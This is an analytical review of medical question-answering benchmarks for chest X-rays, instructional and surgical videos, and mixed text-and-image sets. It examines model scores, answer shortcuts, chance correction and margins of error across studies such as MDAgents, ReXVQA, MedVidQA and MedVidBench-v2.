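Bae and colleagues started from Chest ImaGenome, a set of annotations that link findings to parts of the chest. After they cleaned these, each X-ray had 563 entries such as "lung cancer, left lung", each marked present or absent. They wrote 48 question templates, such as "Is there [finding] in the [body part]?", and a program filled in the blanks, chose an X-ray and looked up the answer. GPT-4 wrote about 16 paraphrases of each template. Harder templates require naming every part of the chest that shows two given findings, or judging whether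 the heart is wider than half the chest, a standard sign of enlargement.

Software produced the annotations for the training questions, while clinicians checked and corrected those for the 500 test X-rays, so the test answers should be more reliable than the 14 software labels. But each entry is marked either present or absent, with no option for "uncertain" or "not mentioned", so some doubtful findings must have become a firm yes or no. One wrong entry can also produce wrong answers to several questions, because rules add further entries based on it. If the annotations place pneumonia in the middle of the left lung, for example, one rule adds it to the left lung as a whole. Other rules add a broader finding wherever a narrower one is recorded.

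The test has 13,793 questions, or about 28 per X-ray. On accuracy, always answering "yes" gets 25.4%, because half the questions ask for a choice or a list instead of a yes or no. Choosing the most common answer for each template gets 32.4%. The best model that Bae and colleagues trained scored 69.2%, with large differences between types of question:

| Type of question | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|
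| Direction from which the X-ray was taken | 98.6% |
| Patient's sex | 90.9% |
| Size of the heart or central chest | 80.2% |
| Whether a finding is present | 79.5% |
| Whether anything is abnormal, and what | 63.9% |
| Which findings are present | 60.2% |
| Where a finding is | 51.9% |

Many questions share an image, as in PathVQA, so the margin of error on the 69.2% is wider than the 0.8 points that 13,793 independent questions would give. It could be as much as four points, the margin for 500 independent X-rays.

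In 2024 Kim and colleagues reported accuracies of 40.0% for GPT-4 with vision and 55.9% for MDAgents on 50 questions, each with a margin of error of about 14 points. They give the size of the test set as 1,531, about a ninth of the original, so they probably drew on a subset. As with PathVQA, training on the dataset probably explains much of the gap between GPT-4 and Bae and colleagues' models, which had trained on 290,000 examples that GPT-4 had not.

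### One hospital and 293 test patients

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of image model on each of four archives, including MIMIC-CXR, and tested them on all four. Performance fell substantially on X-rays from other hospitals, especially on F1. Another model they trained identified which archive an X-ray came from with nearly perfect accuracy. Hospitals differ in their scanners, image processing and text markers, and a model can learn these instead of signs of disease. Models can also rely on medical equipment. Over a quarter of MIMIC-CXR studies show support devices, and a chest drain is a strong hint that doctors have already found and treated a collapsed lung. A model that detects the drain will score well on the archive but miss a collapsed lung in a new patient who has no drain yet.

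Model rankings may carry over to other X-ray archives better than scores do. When Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their test on 1,380 questions from Stanford's X-rays, the order of their eight systems by balanced accuracy barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.976). That is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but it is a fairly easy test of this, because both archives come from large American teaching hospitals and have labels from the CheXpert software.

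The official test split is also less varied than its size suggests. Its 3,269 studies come from only 293 patients, an average of 11 each, compared with three to four in the training data. Someone with a long illness can contribute a dozen similar X-rays, and a model that misreads one will probably misread the rest. Johnson and colleagues picked 687 reports to cover all the findings, the radiologist labelled them, and the test split consists of the patients with those reports. As a result, 89% of the test studies show a finding, against 77% of the training studies.

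### ReXVQA, a larger set from four health systems

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger set of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Its X-rays come from four US health systems rather than MIMIC-CXR, and from several makes of scanner, which reduces the problem of relying on a single hospital.

GPT-4o turned each radiologist's report into bullet points and then wrote questions from them, without seeing the X-ray. About 73% of the questions ask which finding is present or absent, 21% ask for a likely diagnosis, and most of the rest ask where something is. Radiologists reviewed 120 early questions and found that 10.8% had more than one valid answer, 6.7% contained unnecessary comparisons with earlier X-rays, and 3.3% mentioned findings that weren't in the report. Pal and colleagues then revised their prompts and added checks, and a later study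 of 300 questions found two errors. In a separate check of 200 questions against the images, one question did not fit its X-ray.

MedGemma 4B scored highest of the eight models tested, with 83.2% on the 41,007 private test questions. Janus-Pro 7B was second with 66.6%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only commercial model, scored 63.3%. MedGemma was weakest on questions about likely diagnoses (76.7%).

Three radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, answered a random sample of 200 questions. They scored 77.3%, 69.7% and 65.7%, against 83.8% for MedGemma. Pal and colleagues describe this as AI exceeding expert radiologists, which overstates the result. The percentages are consistent with 198 scored questions, on which MedGemma got 13 more right than the best resident. Each of those two scores has a margin of error of five to six points. The answer key also comes from radiology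 reports, so a resident who correctly saw something that the original radiologist left out would be marked wrong.

The result is hard to reconcile with Lotfinia and colleagues' finding that radiologists beat every system, including a newer MedGemma of the same size. After correction for chance, MedGemma scores 0.78 on ReXVQA, while the newer version scores 0.16 on Lotfinia and colleagues' yes/no questions. Some of the difference arises because their study used fully qualified radiologists and a different mix of questions. Many ReXVQA answers may also be guessable from the options, since a text-only model has topped the benchmark's ranking.

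## Medical videos: MedVidQA

MedVidQA is the only one of the nine sets that uses video. Its clips come from YouTube and teach the public practical skills, such as stretching a sore neck or bandaging a wound. As with MIMIC-CXR, the name refers to more than one test. In the original version, a system receives a question and a video and has to find the part of the video that shows the answer. In the version that Kim and colleagues made for their MDAgents comparison, a model chooses between four written answers without having to locate anything in the video.

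### How-to questions from YouTube

Gupta, Attal and Demner-Fushman (2023), in *A dataset for medical instructional video classification and question answering*, started with 6,761 health tasks from wikiHow, a website of how-to articles. An expert kept the 1,677 that are hard to follow without seeing someone do them. The team searched YouTube for each task, took the top four videos and sorted them by hand. Of about 6,000 videos, 1,016 gave medical instruction and came from a source the team trusted, such as a hospital or medical school.

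Three medical informatics experts watched the videos, wrote questions and marked when each answer starts and ends. They produced 3,010 questions on 899 videos, which total almost 96 hours. Their instructions required answers that the video shows and that words alone could not convey. One example question is how to place a tourniquet on a torn fingertip.

The team split the dataset by video, with 800 videos (2,710 questions) for training, 49 videos (145 questions) for development and 50 videos (155 questions) for testing. A test video may still appear in the training data if someone uploaded it to YouTube twice. Test videos average 5 minutes 45 seconds, and the segments that answer the questions average 57 seconds.

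### Scoring by overlap

The original score measures how well the predicted stretch of video overlaps with the marked one. Its name is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (seconds in both spans) / (seconds in at least one of the spans)

Suppose the marked answer runs from 120 to 180 seconds and a system predicts 130 to 200 seconds. The two spans share 50 seconds and together cover 80, so the IoU is 50 / 80 = 0.625. A prediction of 300 to 360 seconds would score zero.

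Researchers average the IoU over all questions and usually give the result as a percentage. They also report the share of questions on which the IoU exceeds 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The prediction above passes at 0.3 and 0.5 but fails at 0.7.

Random guesses get a mean overlap (IoU) of 6% to 7%. A system that always returns the whole video does much better, averaging 17.7% on the test set, because its IoU on each question equals the answer's share of the video. The best model that Gupta and colleagues trained scored 20.2%, only 2.5 percentage points more.

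Even a perfect system would not score 100%, because people disagree about where an answer starts and ends. Two annotators who worked on the same 50 videos wrote 84 questions that matched in meaning. The answer times they marked for these questions differed on average by 2.5 seconds at the start and 3.4 seconds at the end. For an answer of about a minute, that gives an overlap of roughly 90%.

### Most of the score comes from the subtitles

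Li, Weng and colleagues (2022) nearly tripled the best score within months of the dataset's release with a system called VPTSL, described in *Towards Visual-Prompt Temporal Answering Grounding in Medical Instructional Video*. Earlier systems had searched the frames for the start and end of the answer. VPTSL picks the time-stamped subtitle lines where the answer begins and ends. It also uses the frames to estimate which part of the video is relevant.

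| System | Input besides the question | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 6.0% |
| Returning the whole video | None | about 18% |
| Best model of Gupta and colleagues | Frames | 20.2% |
| RaNet, a general system for finding moments in videos | Frames | 27.5% |
| RaNet | Frames and subtitles | 29.5% |
| VPTSL without its visual signal | Subtitles | 55.4% |
| VPTSL | Subtitles and frames | 57.8% |

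The frames added 2.4 points, which may be noise on 155 questions from 50 videos. RaNet gained little from subtitles because Li and colleagues simply joined the text to the question, and RaNet still had to choose among frames. VPTSL depends heavily on what its language model learned beforehand. A copy that started from random values scored 18.8%, about the same as returning the whole video as the answer.

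This result seems to conflict with the rule that words alone must not convey the answer. But Gupta and colleagues also accepted only videos whose narration clearly describes the steps on screen, so the transcript shows when each step happens. A person needs to see a neck stretch to copy it, but a system that only has to find when it occurs can usually do so from the narration.

Competitions extended the task. *Overview of the MedVidQA 2022 Shared Task on Medical Video Question-Answering* (Gupta and Demner-Fushman, 2022) describes the first competition, which also asked systems to classify videos. *TRECVID 2023*, part of a series of video evaluations by the US standards agency NIST, added a task in which systems wrote instructional questions from a video. Later entrants also had to find the right video. One entry, *PolySmart @ TRECVid 2024 Medical Video Question Answering* (2024), chose its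 candidate videos from transcripts alone and used the frames only to locate the answer within them.

### GPT-4's answer options

The original answer key contains only times, so Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write the right option as well as three wrong ones for each question. In their sample question, about corner stretches for neck pain, a reader can pick the right answer from the wording alone. The right option, leaning into a corner with the elbows up at shoulder level, is the only one that mentions a corner. The wrong options are jumping jacks and push-ups, which aren't stretches, and touching the toes, which stretches the legs and back. The right option is the longest, a clue that Yao and colleagues also found in their radiology cases. Harder wrong options would describe other things a person might do in a corner, such as standing with the back against it or raising the arms straight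 overhead. To reject those, a reader would have to know the stretch or watch it.

The scores suggest that many of the 155 questions are harder than this example, at least for the model tested. Gemini Pro Vision, an early Google model, scored 37.9% when asked directly, against a chance level of 25%. It scored 49.2% with worked examples and a majority vote over several chains of reasoning. A weighted vote among several agents scored 57.8%, and MDAgents scored 56.2%.

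Gemini Pro Vision was also weak on text questions, so its low scores may be a poor measure of how hard the video questions are. With 50 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 14 points. Kim and colleagues also report that a rival system, MedAgents, scored 51.6% in their main results and 61.6% in the fuller ones. If the higher figure is right, MedAgents did best on this set.

VPTSL's mean overlap in 2022 and the weighted vote's accuracy in 2024 are both 57.8%, but they measure different things. VPTSL's predicted spans overlapped the marked ones by 57.8% on average, where returning the whole video would get about 18%. The weighted vote chose the right sentence 57.8% of the time, where guessing would get 25%. A model could do very well on the multiple-choice test without seeing the video, and a system could find the right part of a video by matching words in the subtitles without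 being able to describe what that part shows.

### Frames and transcripts

Current models generally receive a video as a limited number of still frames, sometimes with a transcript of the speech. The number of frames matters because the part of a MedVidQA video that answers the question can be as short as three seconds. The average video lasts 383 seconds, so a model given 180 frames would get one about every two seconds, while a model given eight would get one about every 48 seconds and could miss the answer entirely.

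Many models also merge each pair of neighbouring frames into one block of data to save computation. Gao, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models*, found that these models therefore answer a question about one moment using a blend of two. To avoid this, they replaced the neighbouring frame with a copy of the frame in question. They tested the change on a model drawing boxes around surgical instruments in recordings from hospitals absent from its training data. With no further training, its overlap score (the same formula, with areas in place of seconds) rose from 33.9% to 54.7%. Doubling the number of pixels without copying the frame gave 33.7%.

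Access to a transcript can matter even more than the number of frames, as the 2022 results show. The same model could therefore get very different MedVidQA scores depending on how many frames it received and whether it had the subtitles, so a published score means little without those details. On the multiple-choice version, a model might also answer correctly from the wording of the options.

### M³-Med and the 2026 competition

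In *M³-Med*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to write questions that can't be answered from subtitles. Their benchmark has 12,747 questions on 3,748 videos in Chinese and English. Doctors wrote the questions, medical students marked the times, and senior experts checked the work. The team also built a knowledge graph for each video, listing the things mentioned or shown and the relations between them.

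The doctors wrote both simple and complex questions for each video. The subtitles should be enough to answer a simple question. A complex question requires a model to pick out something in the text, find it on screen and combine the information from both. Complex questions share fewer words with the subtitles, so matching keywords helps less.

The set has some quality problems. Liu and colleagues screened every video by hand for medical relevance, but their examples of English questions include how to get a bluesy sound from a musical scale, how to check whether a fuse has blown and how to remove chewing gum from hair. They also had a second annotator re-mark 10% of the answers, but flagged only cases of very low agreement (a kappa below 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

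The scores below are mean overlaps on the English questions. GPT-4o received no frames in these tests.

| Who answered | Input besides the question | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had not worked on the annotation | The video | 73.3% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, a general model | Frames and subtitles | 48.8% | 40.7% |
| PBL, a system built for this task | Frames and subtitles | 42.0% | 36.9% |
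| GPT-4o | Subtitles and knowledge graph | 20.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o | Subtitles | 4.8% | 4.1% |

On the Chinese questions, people scored about 80% and Qwen2.5-VL about 45%. Liu and colleagues call the human results near-perfect, which is generous, although people rarely pick exactly the same seconds of video. Models trailed people by 24 points or more. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better on complex questions than on simple ones. The study is from 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

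The subtitles-only results are hard to believe. All four systems scored between 4% and 5%, worse than random guessing on MedVidQA, even on the simple questions that subtitles should answer. Some related figures are impossible. In a harder version of the task, a system searches a collection of videos and offers up to 50 answers. Only the best answer counts, so offering more can't lower the score. Yet one subtitles-only system scores 8.0% with one answer and 1.7% with 50. These subtitles-only results are not good evidence that the questions require the video.

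A later competition from the same team gives more plausible scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the NLPCC 2026 Shared Task 1*, tested systems on 1,111 Chinese and English questions about instructional videos. Their system that used only subtitles, built on the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, scored 29.3%. Their system that used frames and subtitles scored 30.7%. The winning entry, from Amazon, scored 39.1%.

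The scores are lower than VPTSL's 57.8%, but they come from different questions. The gap of 1.4 points between the team's two systems suggests that the frames still added little, although a stronger visual system might use them better. The organisers labelled each question as simple or complex but combined the two kinds in their results, which therefore don't show whether frames helped more on the questions that need them. Small differences in the table also deserve little trust, because in one row random guesses exceed an IoU of 0.5 more often than they exceed 0.3, which is impossible.

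All these scores are for systems that were given the right video. In the competition's search task, the best system ranked the right video first only 37.5% of the time. When systems had to find the video and then the answer within it, the best mean overlap for a single attempt was 16.5%.

### Surgical and diagnostic video

Instructional videos like those in MedVidQA are unusually easy material because the maker has edited the clip, pointed the camera at the action and explained each step aloud. A surgical recording can be hours of unnarrated footage from a camera inside the body, with questions about the stage of the operation, the instruments or the safety of the next cut. In a diagnostic video, such as a colonoscopy, the model has to notice disease that may be visible for only a few seconds. A good MedVidQA score is therefore very little evidence of how well a model handles surgical or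 diagnostic videos.

MedVidBench-v2, which Gao and colleagues introduced in November 2026, covers mostly surgical video, with some colonoscopy and nursing procedures. It combines 18 public datasets into 34 tasks, with 16,361 test questions. Its designers started by asking how well a model could do without the video, and found several ways to score well:

- A clip's position in its recording was enough to name the current step of a stomach-bypass operation in 37% of questions. Always naming the most common step was right in 7%.
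- Some prompts listed only a few possible answers, which ruled out most of the wrong ones.
- A standard score for the Critical View of Safety, a set of checks that surgeons make before cutting during gallbladder removal, gave 66.4 out of 100 to a system that always answered "never met". No trained model did as well, because most of the criteria are never met in the test videos.

Gao and colleagues removed the position information and listed every possible label in the prompt. They also changed the safety score so that giving the same answer every time scores 50, as with balanced accuracy on chest X-rays. Then they trained Qwen3.5 4B, a small general model, on the benchmark's training questions and tested it with and without video frames. The commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, received one worked example instead of this training.

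| Task (scores out of 100) | Trained 4B model | Same model, no frames | Most common answer | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one label, such as the phase of an operation | 70.1 | 28.2 | 22.7 | 38.0 |
| Listing all the instruments or actions | 69.7 | 29.5 | 37.6 | 39.9 |
| Putting steps in order | 78.2 | 32.6 | 5.1 | 34.1 |
| Drawing a box around an instrument or polyp | 44.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 23.8 |
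| Finding when an action happens | 54.0 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 26.7 |
| Finding when a safety criterion is first met | 51.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 44.3 |

The frames raise scores by a large margin in the first four rows, so most of those scores depend on the video. In the safety row they add almost nothing, and no model clearly beat always giving the same answer. Part of the difficulty may lie in the task, because the experts who rated individual frames for these criteria disagreed on at least one criterion in 63% of the test frames.

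GPT-6 Luna was the strongest commercial model in most rows, but at listing instruments and actions it barely beat always giving the most common answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 24.8 at choosing a label, two points more than always giving the most common label. The commercial models' lack of training on these tasks probably explains much of their deficit. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

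The scores for finding when an action happens are misleading even after the audit. In 30% of these questions the action never occurs and "none" earns full marks, so always answering "none" scores 35.9. Hulu-Med, a medical model that mostly answered "none", scored 33.5, almost twice the 17.4 of the untrained Qwen3.8 27B. But when the action did occur, Hulu-Med almost never found it, scoring 0.6 against Qwen3.8's 24.4. Gao and colleagues therefore also report separate scores for deciding whether the action occurs and for finding it.

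They also built a harder test by cutting whole recordings into windows of fixed length, regardless of what happens in them. A clip that someone has cut around an event reveals roughly where the event is. For one type of operation, dividing each clip into two equal halves scored 77.4 on the timing of a description, against 78.3 for a trained model.

| Model | Deciding whether the event occurs | Finding it |
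|---|---|---|
| Always "none" | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.3 | 7.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.2 | 46.8 |
| Trained 4B model | 86.7 | 57.7 |

This is closer to what software in an operating theatre would face, because nobody would have cut the recording around the important moments first.

The advantage of training also depends on the type of video. On gallbladder operations from hospitals absent from the training data, the trained 4B model scored 72.5 at drawing boxes around instruments, against 37.0 for GPT-6 Luna. On colonoscopy images from another hospital, it scored 38.9 at drawing boxes around polyps, against 36.8 for GPT-6 Luna. With only 48 colonoscopy questions, that gap is too small to separate the models. Each question also involves locating a polyp at a stated time, which is easier than noticing one during an examination.

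## Comparing accuracy across text, image and video sets

In 2024 Kim and colleagues ran all nine question sets, plus a tenth called SymCat, in a single experiment. Their models are several generations old and the scores are outdated, but few studies have compared text, images and video. When the models simply answered the questions, average accuracy was about 71% on text, 49% on images and 38% on video. The gap between images and video disappears on closer inspection, so these figures don't show that video is harder for AI than images. The gap between text and images is real, but the images are only one of several causes.

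### The MDAgents experiment

The paper's own method, MDAgents, matches the size of a team of AI agents to the complexity of the question. An agent is a copy of a language model with an assigned role, such as cardiologist. A "moderator" agent first rates the question as low, moderate or high in complexity. A single agent answers low-complexity questions after reading three worked examples. For a moderate question, a "recruiter" picks several specialists, who discuss the case in rounds until they agree. The moderator gives them comments when they disagree. For a high-complexity question, several teams write reports in turn, and a final agent reads them and chooses the answer. Low-complexity questions took about 15 seconds on average, and high-complexity questions took 226.

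SymCat, like DDXPlus, consists of computer-generated patients. The sample patient is a 42-year-old woman with cramps that get worse after meals, lumpy stools, gas and bloating. The options are asthma, irritable bowel syndrome, viral meningitis and a bacterial gut infection. Two of the three wrong options have nothing to do with the gut, which may help explain why SymCat got the highest scores of the ten.

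Kim and colleagues used 50 questions per set and ran each test three times with different random seeds. GPT-4 answered the text questions, its vision version answered the image questions, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision answered the MedVidQA video questions, which GPT-4 had already turned into multiple choice. The samples were probably small because of cost. They estimated that running MDAgents on the full test sets, without MedVidQA, would cost about $172,700.

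The comparison covers MDAgents and 14 other methods, ranging from asking a plain question (zero-shot) to having groups of agents vote or debate. The table gives the zero-shot score and the best score any method reached.

| Set | Modality | Zero-shot | Best score | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Text | 75.0% | 88.7% | MDAgents |
| PubMedQA | Text | 61.5% | 79.7% | ReConcile, a group debate |
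| DDXPlus | Text | 70.3% | 77.9% | MDAgents |
| SymCat | Text | 88.7% | 93.1% | MDAgents |
| JAMA cases | Text | 62.0% | 71.0% | Ensemble refinement, one model revising several drafts |
| MedBullets | Text | 67.0% | 80.8% | MDAgents |
| PathVQA | Image + text | 57.9% | 65.3% | MDAgents |
| PMC-VQA | Image + text | 49.0% | 56.4% | MDAgents |
| MIMIC-CXR | Image + text | 40.0% | 55.9% | MDAgents |
| MedVidQA | Video + text | 37.9% | 57.8% | Weighted vote of several agents |

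MDAgents came first on seven sets, but it led the runner-up by only 1.2 to 5.2 points, and a five-point lead on 50 questions amounts to two or three answers. A larger test gives more convincing evidence. On all 1,273 MedQA questions with five options, GPT-4o mini scored 71.5% when asked directly and 83.6% with MDAgents, while the best rival method scored 80.2%.

### Averages by modality and by task

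The averages depend on which sets they include. The zero-shot text average is 70.8% with SymCat and 67.2% without it. Video has only one set, so its average is the MedVidQA score.

Kim and colleagues also group the sets by task. Their "medical knowledge retrieval" group contains MedQA, PubMedQA, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and MedVidQA, and averages 56.3% zero-shot. The "clinical reasoning and diagnostic" group contains the other five and averages 65.6%. This average is higher because only one of the five sets has images or video, compared with three in the first group, not because clinical reasoning is easier than recalling facts. On the text sets alone, the two groups average 68.3% and 72.0%, and the second falls to 66.4% without SymCat.

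The grouping is also debatable. It puts MedQA under knowledge retrieval and MedBullets under clinical reasoning, although both consist mostly of patient cases in the style of the same licensing exam.

The averages by modality are more interesting when the setup changes. The paper's appendix reports results for Gemini on all ten sets and from a rerun with newer models on 100 questions per set.

| Setup | Text | Image | Video |
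|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Gemini for video), zero-shot | 70.8% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| Same models, best method on each set | 81.9% | 59.2% | 57.8% |
| Gemini throughout, zero-shot | 54.8% | 43.6% | 37.9% |
| Gemini throughout, MDAgents | 57.1% | 60.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o mini (Gemini 1.5 Flash for video), 100 questions, zero-shot | 62.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |

The 11-point gap between images and video shrinks to 1.4 points when the best method is used for each set, and in the rerun accuracy is slightly higher on video. When Gemini is used for every set, the zero-shot gap between text and images is 11 points, half the size of GPT-4's, and it falls to about four points without SymCat. With MDAgents, Gemini was more accurate on the image sets than on the text sets.

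That last reversal is tentative, because it depends partly on Gemini's poor text scores (42.9% on MedBullets, for example) and the samples are small. The "Gemini" label also probably covers two related models, one for text and one that accepts images. Still, the order of the modalities changes with the model and the prompt, so it is weak evidence about the effect of modality itself.

### Correcting for chance and for sample size

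Guessing earns 50% on PathVQA and 20% on a five-option MedQA question, so the chance-corrected scores are:

MedQA: (0.750 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.69

PathVQA: (0.579 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.16

MedQA's lead in accuracy is 17 points, which doesn't sound enormous. After the correction, its score is more than four times as high as PathVQA's. (With four options, MedQA would get 0.67.)

The next table applies the same correction to the other sets and adds 95% intervals for 50 questions, from the simple formula.

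| Set | Chance level | Accuracy, with interval | Chance-corrected score, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymCat | 25% | 88.7% (80 to 97) | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.97) |
| MedQA | 20% | 75.0% (63 to 87) | 0.69 (0.54 to 0.84) |
| MedBullets | 25% | 67.0% (54 to 80) | 0.56 (0.39 to 0.73) |
| JAMA cases | 25% | 62.0% (49 to 75) | 0.49 (0.31 to 0.67) |
| PubMedQA | 33.3% | 61.5% (48 to 75) | 0.42 (0.22 to 0.62) |
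| DDXPlus | 50%, if all questions have two options | 70.3% (58 to 83) | 0.41 (0.15 to 0.66) |
| PMC-VQA | 25% | 49.0% (35 to 63) | 0.32 (0.14 to 0.50) |
| MedVidQA | 25% | 37.9% (24 to 51) | 0.17 (−0.01 to 0.35) |
| PathVQA | 50% | 57.9% (44 to 72) | 0.16 (−0.12 to 0.43) |
| MIMIC-CXR | Varies by question | 40.0% (26 to 54) | Unclear |

PathVQA has the highest accuracy of the three image sets, but after the correction it is below PMC-VQA and level with MedVidQA. The intervals for PathVQA and MedVidQA both include zero, so neither result is distinguishable from guessing.

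The correction for guessing depends heavily on the assumed number of options. DDXPlus gets 0.41 if its questions have two options, as its sample question does. If the model had to choose among all 49 diseases, the same 70.3% accuracy would give 0.70, and DDXPlus would rank second instead of sixth. The correction is even less reliable for MIMIC-CXR. An accuracy of 40.0% would be below chance on yes/no questions, but many of its questions ask for a choice or a list, and Kim and colleagues do not report the mix. PubMedQA's 0.42 is also too generous, because always answering "yes" would score 55.2% on the full set, only about six points less than GPT-4 did.

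The intervals assume that the three runs used the same 50 questions. If each run had drawn new ones, each set would have 150 questions and the margins would be about 40% smaller. The paper is unclear on this, but the zero-shot scores on nine of the sets varied by only one to five points between runs, which suggests the questions were the same, since scores on new samples of 50 would usually vary by six or seven. Some runs must also have been incomplete, because an average over three full runs of 50 questions is always a multiple of two-thirds of a point, and seven of the zero-shot scores, including 75.0% and 57.9%, are not.

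With 50 questions per set, two scores usually have to differ by 18 or 19 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The text score is clearly higher in ten of the 18 possible pairs of a text set and an image set: all six with MIMIC-CXR, three with PMC-VQA and one with PathVQA. The 17-point gap between MedQA and PathVQA is slightly too small to count, but on the chance-corrected scale the gap is 0.53, which exceeds the margin of 0.31.

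Averaging over several sets gives more certainty. The zero-shot text average is 21.8 points above the image average, with a margin of error of about nine points, so that gap is not due to sampling chance. The image average is 11.1 points above MedVidQA, but the margin is about 16 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. The ranking of individual sets is mostly unreliable. SymCat is near the top and MIMIC-CXR and MedVidQA are near the bottom, but the order in between could change with another 50 questions.

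### What changes along with the modality

A real gap between text sets and image sets need not be a gap between text and images. At least five other things change:

- The model. GPT-4 beat Gemini by 16 points on the text sets and by five on the image sets, so using Gemini for the video set alone makes it hard to compare with anything else.
- The number of options, which is between two and five for most sets.
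- The source of the questions. Exam writers produced MedQA and software produced PathVQA, and faulty questions lower a score even if the model reads images perfectly.
- The task, which is mostly to make a decision in the text sets and to describe a picture in the image sets.
- The difficulty, which is the hardest to measure because few of the sets have a human score on the same questions.

MDAgents classed 64% of the text questions as highly complex, but 55% of the image questions and 87% of the video questions as low in complexity. Yet accuracy was lowest on the questions it rated easiest. Kim and colleagues take the ratings to mean that pictures and video often give the model clear cues. The accuracy figures hardly support that, and a simpler reading is that the moderator judged the wording, which is short and plain in the image and video sets. The ratings also had almost no correlation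 with those of three physicians on 50 MedQA questions (between −0.09 and 0.11 for four models), although the physicians did not agree much with one another either.

### GPT-5 on text and on images

Later studies remove one of these differences by testing the same model on text and image questions under one protocol. In March 2026, Florea and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and its predecessor GPT-4o, asking for step-by-step reasoning and then a single-letter answer. Their test sets included VQA-RAD (yes/no questions about radiology images), BraTS (MRI scans of brain tumours), EMBED (mammograms) and MedXpertQA (hard exam questions, half text-only and half with images).

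| Set | Modality | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 4 options | Text | 91.0% | 95.8% | 4.8 |
| MedXpertQA text half, reasoning questions | Text | 30.6% | 57.0% | 26.3 |
| MedXpertQA image half, reasoning questions | Image + text | 40.7% | 70.0% | 29.3 |
| PathVQA, closed questions | Image + text | 69.0% | 70.9% | 1.9 |
| VQA-RAD | Image + text | 69.9% | 70.9% | 1.0 |
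| BraTS, average of three tumour types | Image + text | 41.5% | 43.7% | 2.2 |
| EMBED, whether a finding is malignant | Image + text | 42.5% | 52.8% | 10.3 |

GPT-5's accuracy on image sets ranges from 44% to 70% or more. GPT-5 improved by 26 to 29 points on the MedXpertQA reasoning questions, with or without images, but by only one or two points on PathVQA, VQA-RAD and BraTS. GPT-5 seems to reason much better about a case but to interpret images only slightly better, which would explain why a question's modality alone is a poor guide to how much a new model will improve on it. Mammograms are a partial exception, but GPT-5 remains far behind specialised software there. One such system, Mammo-CLIP, has a reported accuracy of 82.3% on EMBED malignancy, though under a different test procedure.

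The VQA-RAD row is uncertain because two papers report conflicting scores. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* (Hu, Eidex and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.9% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for the smaller GPT-5 mini. Florea and colleagues, who work in the same department, reported the same two figures the other way round. The scores for the other two models are identical in both papers, although the papers describe different methods, one using step-by-step prompting and the other forbidding it. One paper has probably swapped two columns. The difference is only ten of 251 questions, so it changes little here, but it weakens Florea and colleagues' suggestion that larger models may be more cautious on small image sets.

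Hu and colleagues also found little difference between text and image accuracy in one pair of results. GPT-5 scored 90.7% on 150 text questions modelled on the medical physicist certification exam and 92.3% on the closed questions in SLAKE, a radiology image set. SLAKE often asks which organ or type of scan is in the picture, while the physics exam requires calculation, so easy image questions can produce the same score as hard text questions.

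### OctoMed and the effect of training

Ossowski and colleagues compared ten models on three groups of benchmarks. Five text sets, including MedQA, contain exam-style questions. Four image sets, including PMC-VQA, contain questions that usually require some reasoning. Another five image sets require only a category, such as the type of brain tumour on an MRI scan or the severity of eye disease in a photograph of the retina.

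| Model | Text | Images, reasoning | Images, sorting into categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 58.1% | 54.0% |
| OctoMed 7B | 67.8% | 50.4% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 66.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% |
| Lingshu 7B | 49.6% | 42.5% | 54.7% |
| QoQ-Med 7B | 48.8% | 37.5% | 56.2% |

All ten models scored 7 to 22 points higher on the text group than on the image questions that require reasoning. This pattern is more consistent than any in the MDAgents results, and each row uses one model throughout. But it does not extend to the category tasks. Two medical models, Lingshu and QoQ-Med, did best on those, and OctoMed did about as well on them as on text.

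Training explains much of this. Before building OctoMed, Ossowski and colleagues trained copies of a small model, each on one kind of question, and each copy improved most on benchmarks of that kind. A low image score may therefore mean that a developer trained the model mostly on text. The researchers also averaged each model's scores over five runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in the answers but not the uncertainty from a limited set of questions.

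*Hulu-Med* (2025) reports results on 30 benchmarks for a single medical model that accepts text, flat images, 3D scans and video. This avoids the switch from GPT-4 to Gemini that makes the MDAgents video result hard to compare, but the benchmarks still differ in their questions, answer options and tasks.

### Text and image questions from the same kind of exam

Another approach is to keep the source of the questions constant. For *MedXpertQA*, Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) collected 37,543 questions from licensing exams, specialist exams and image quizzes for doctors, and kept 4,460 of the hardest. The text and image halves look like a natural experiment on modality. GPT-4o scored 30.4% on the text half and 42.8% on the image half, and all the other models tested on both also did better with images.

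The number of options accounts for much of this gap. Zuo and colleagues expanded the text questions to ten options but kept the image questions at five, because many of the image questions' options depend on the picture, which makes it hard to add more. After correction for chance, GPT-4o scores 0.23 on text and 0.29 on images, so a raw gap of 12 points shrinks to 0.06. GPT-5's corrected scores on the reasoning questions are 0.52 on text and 0.63 on images.

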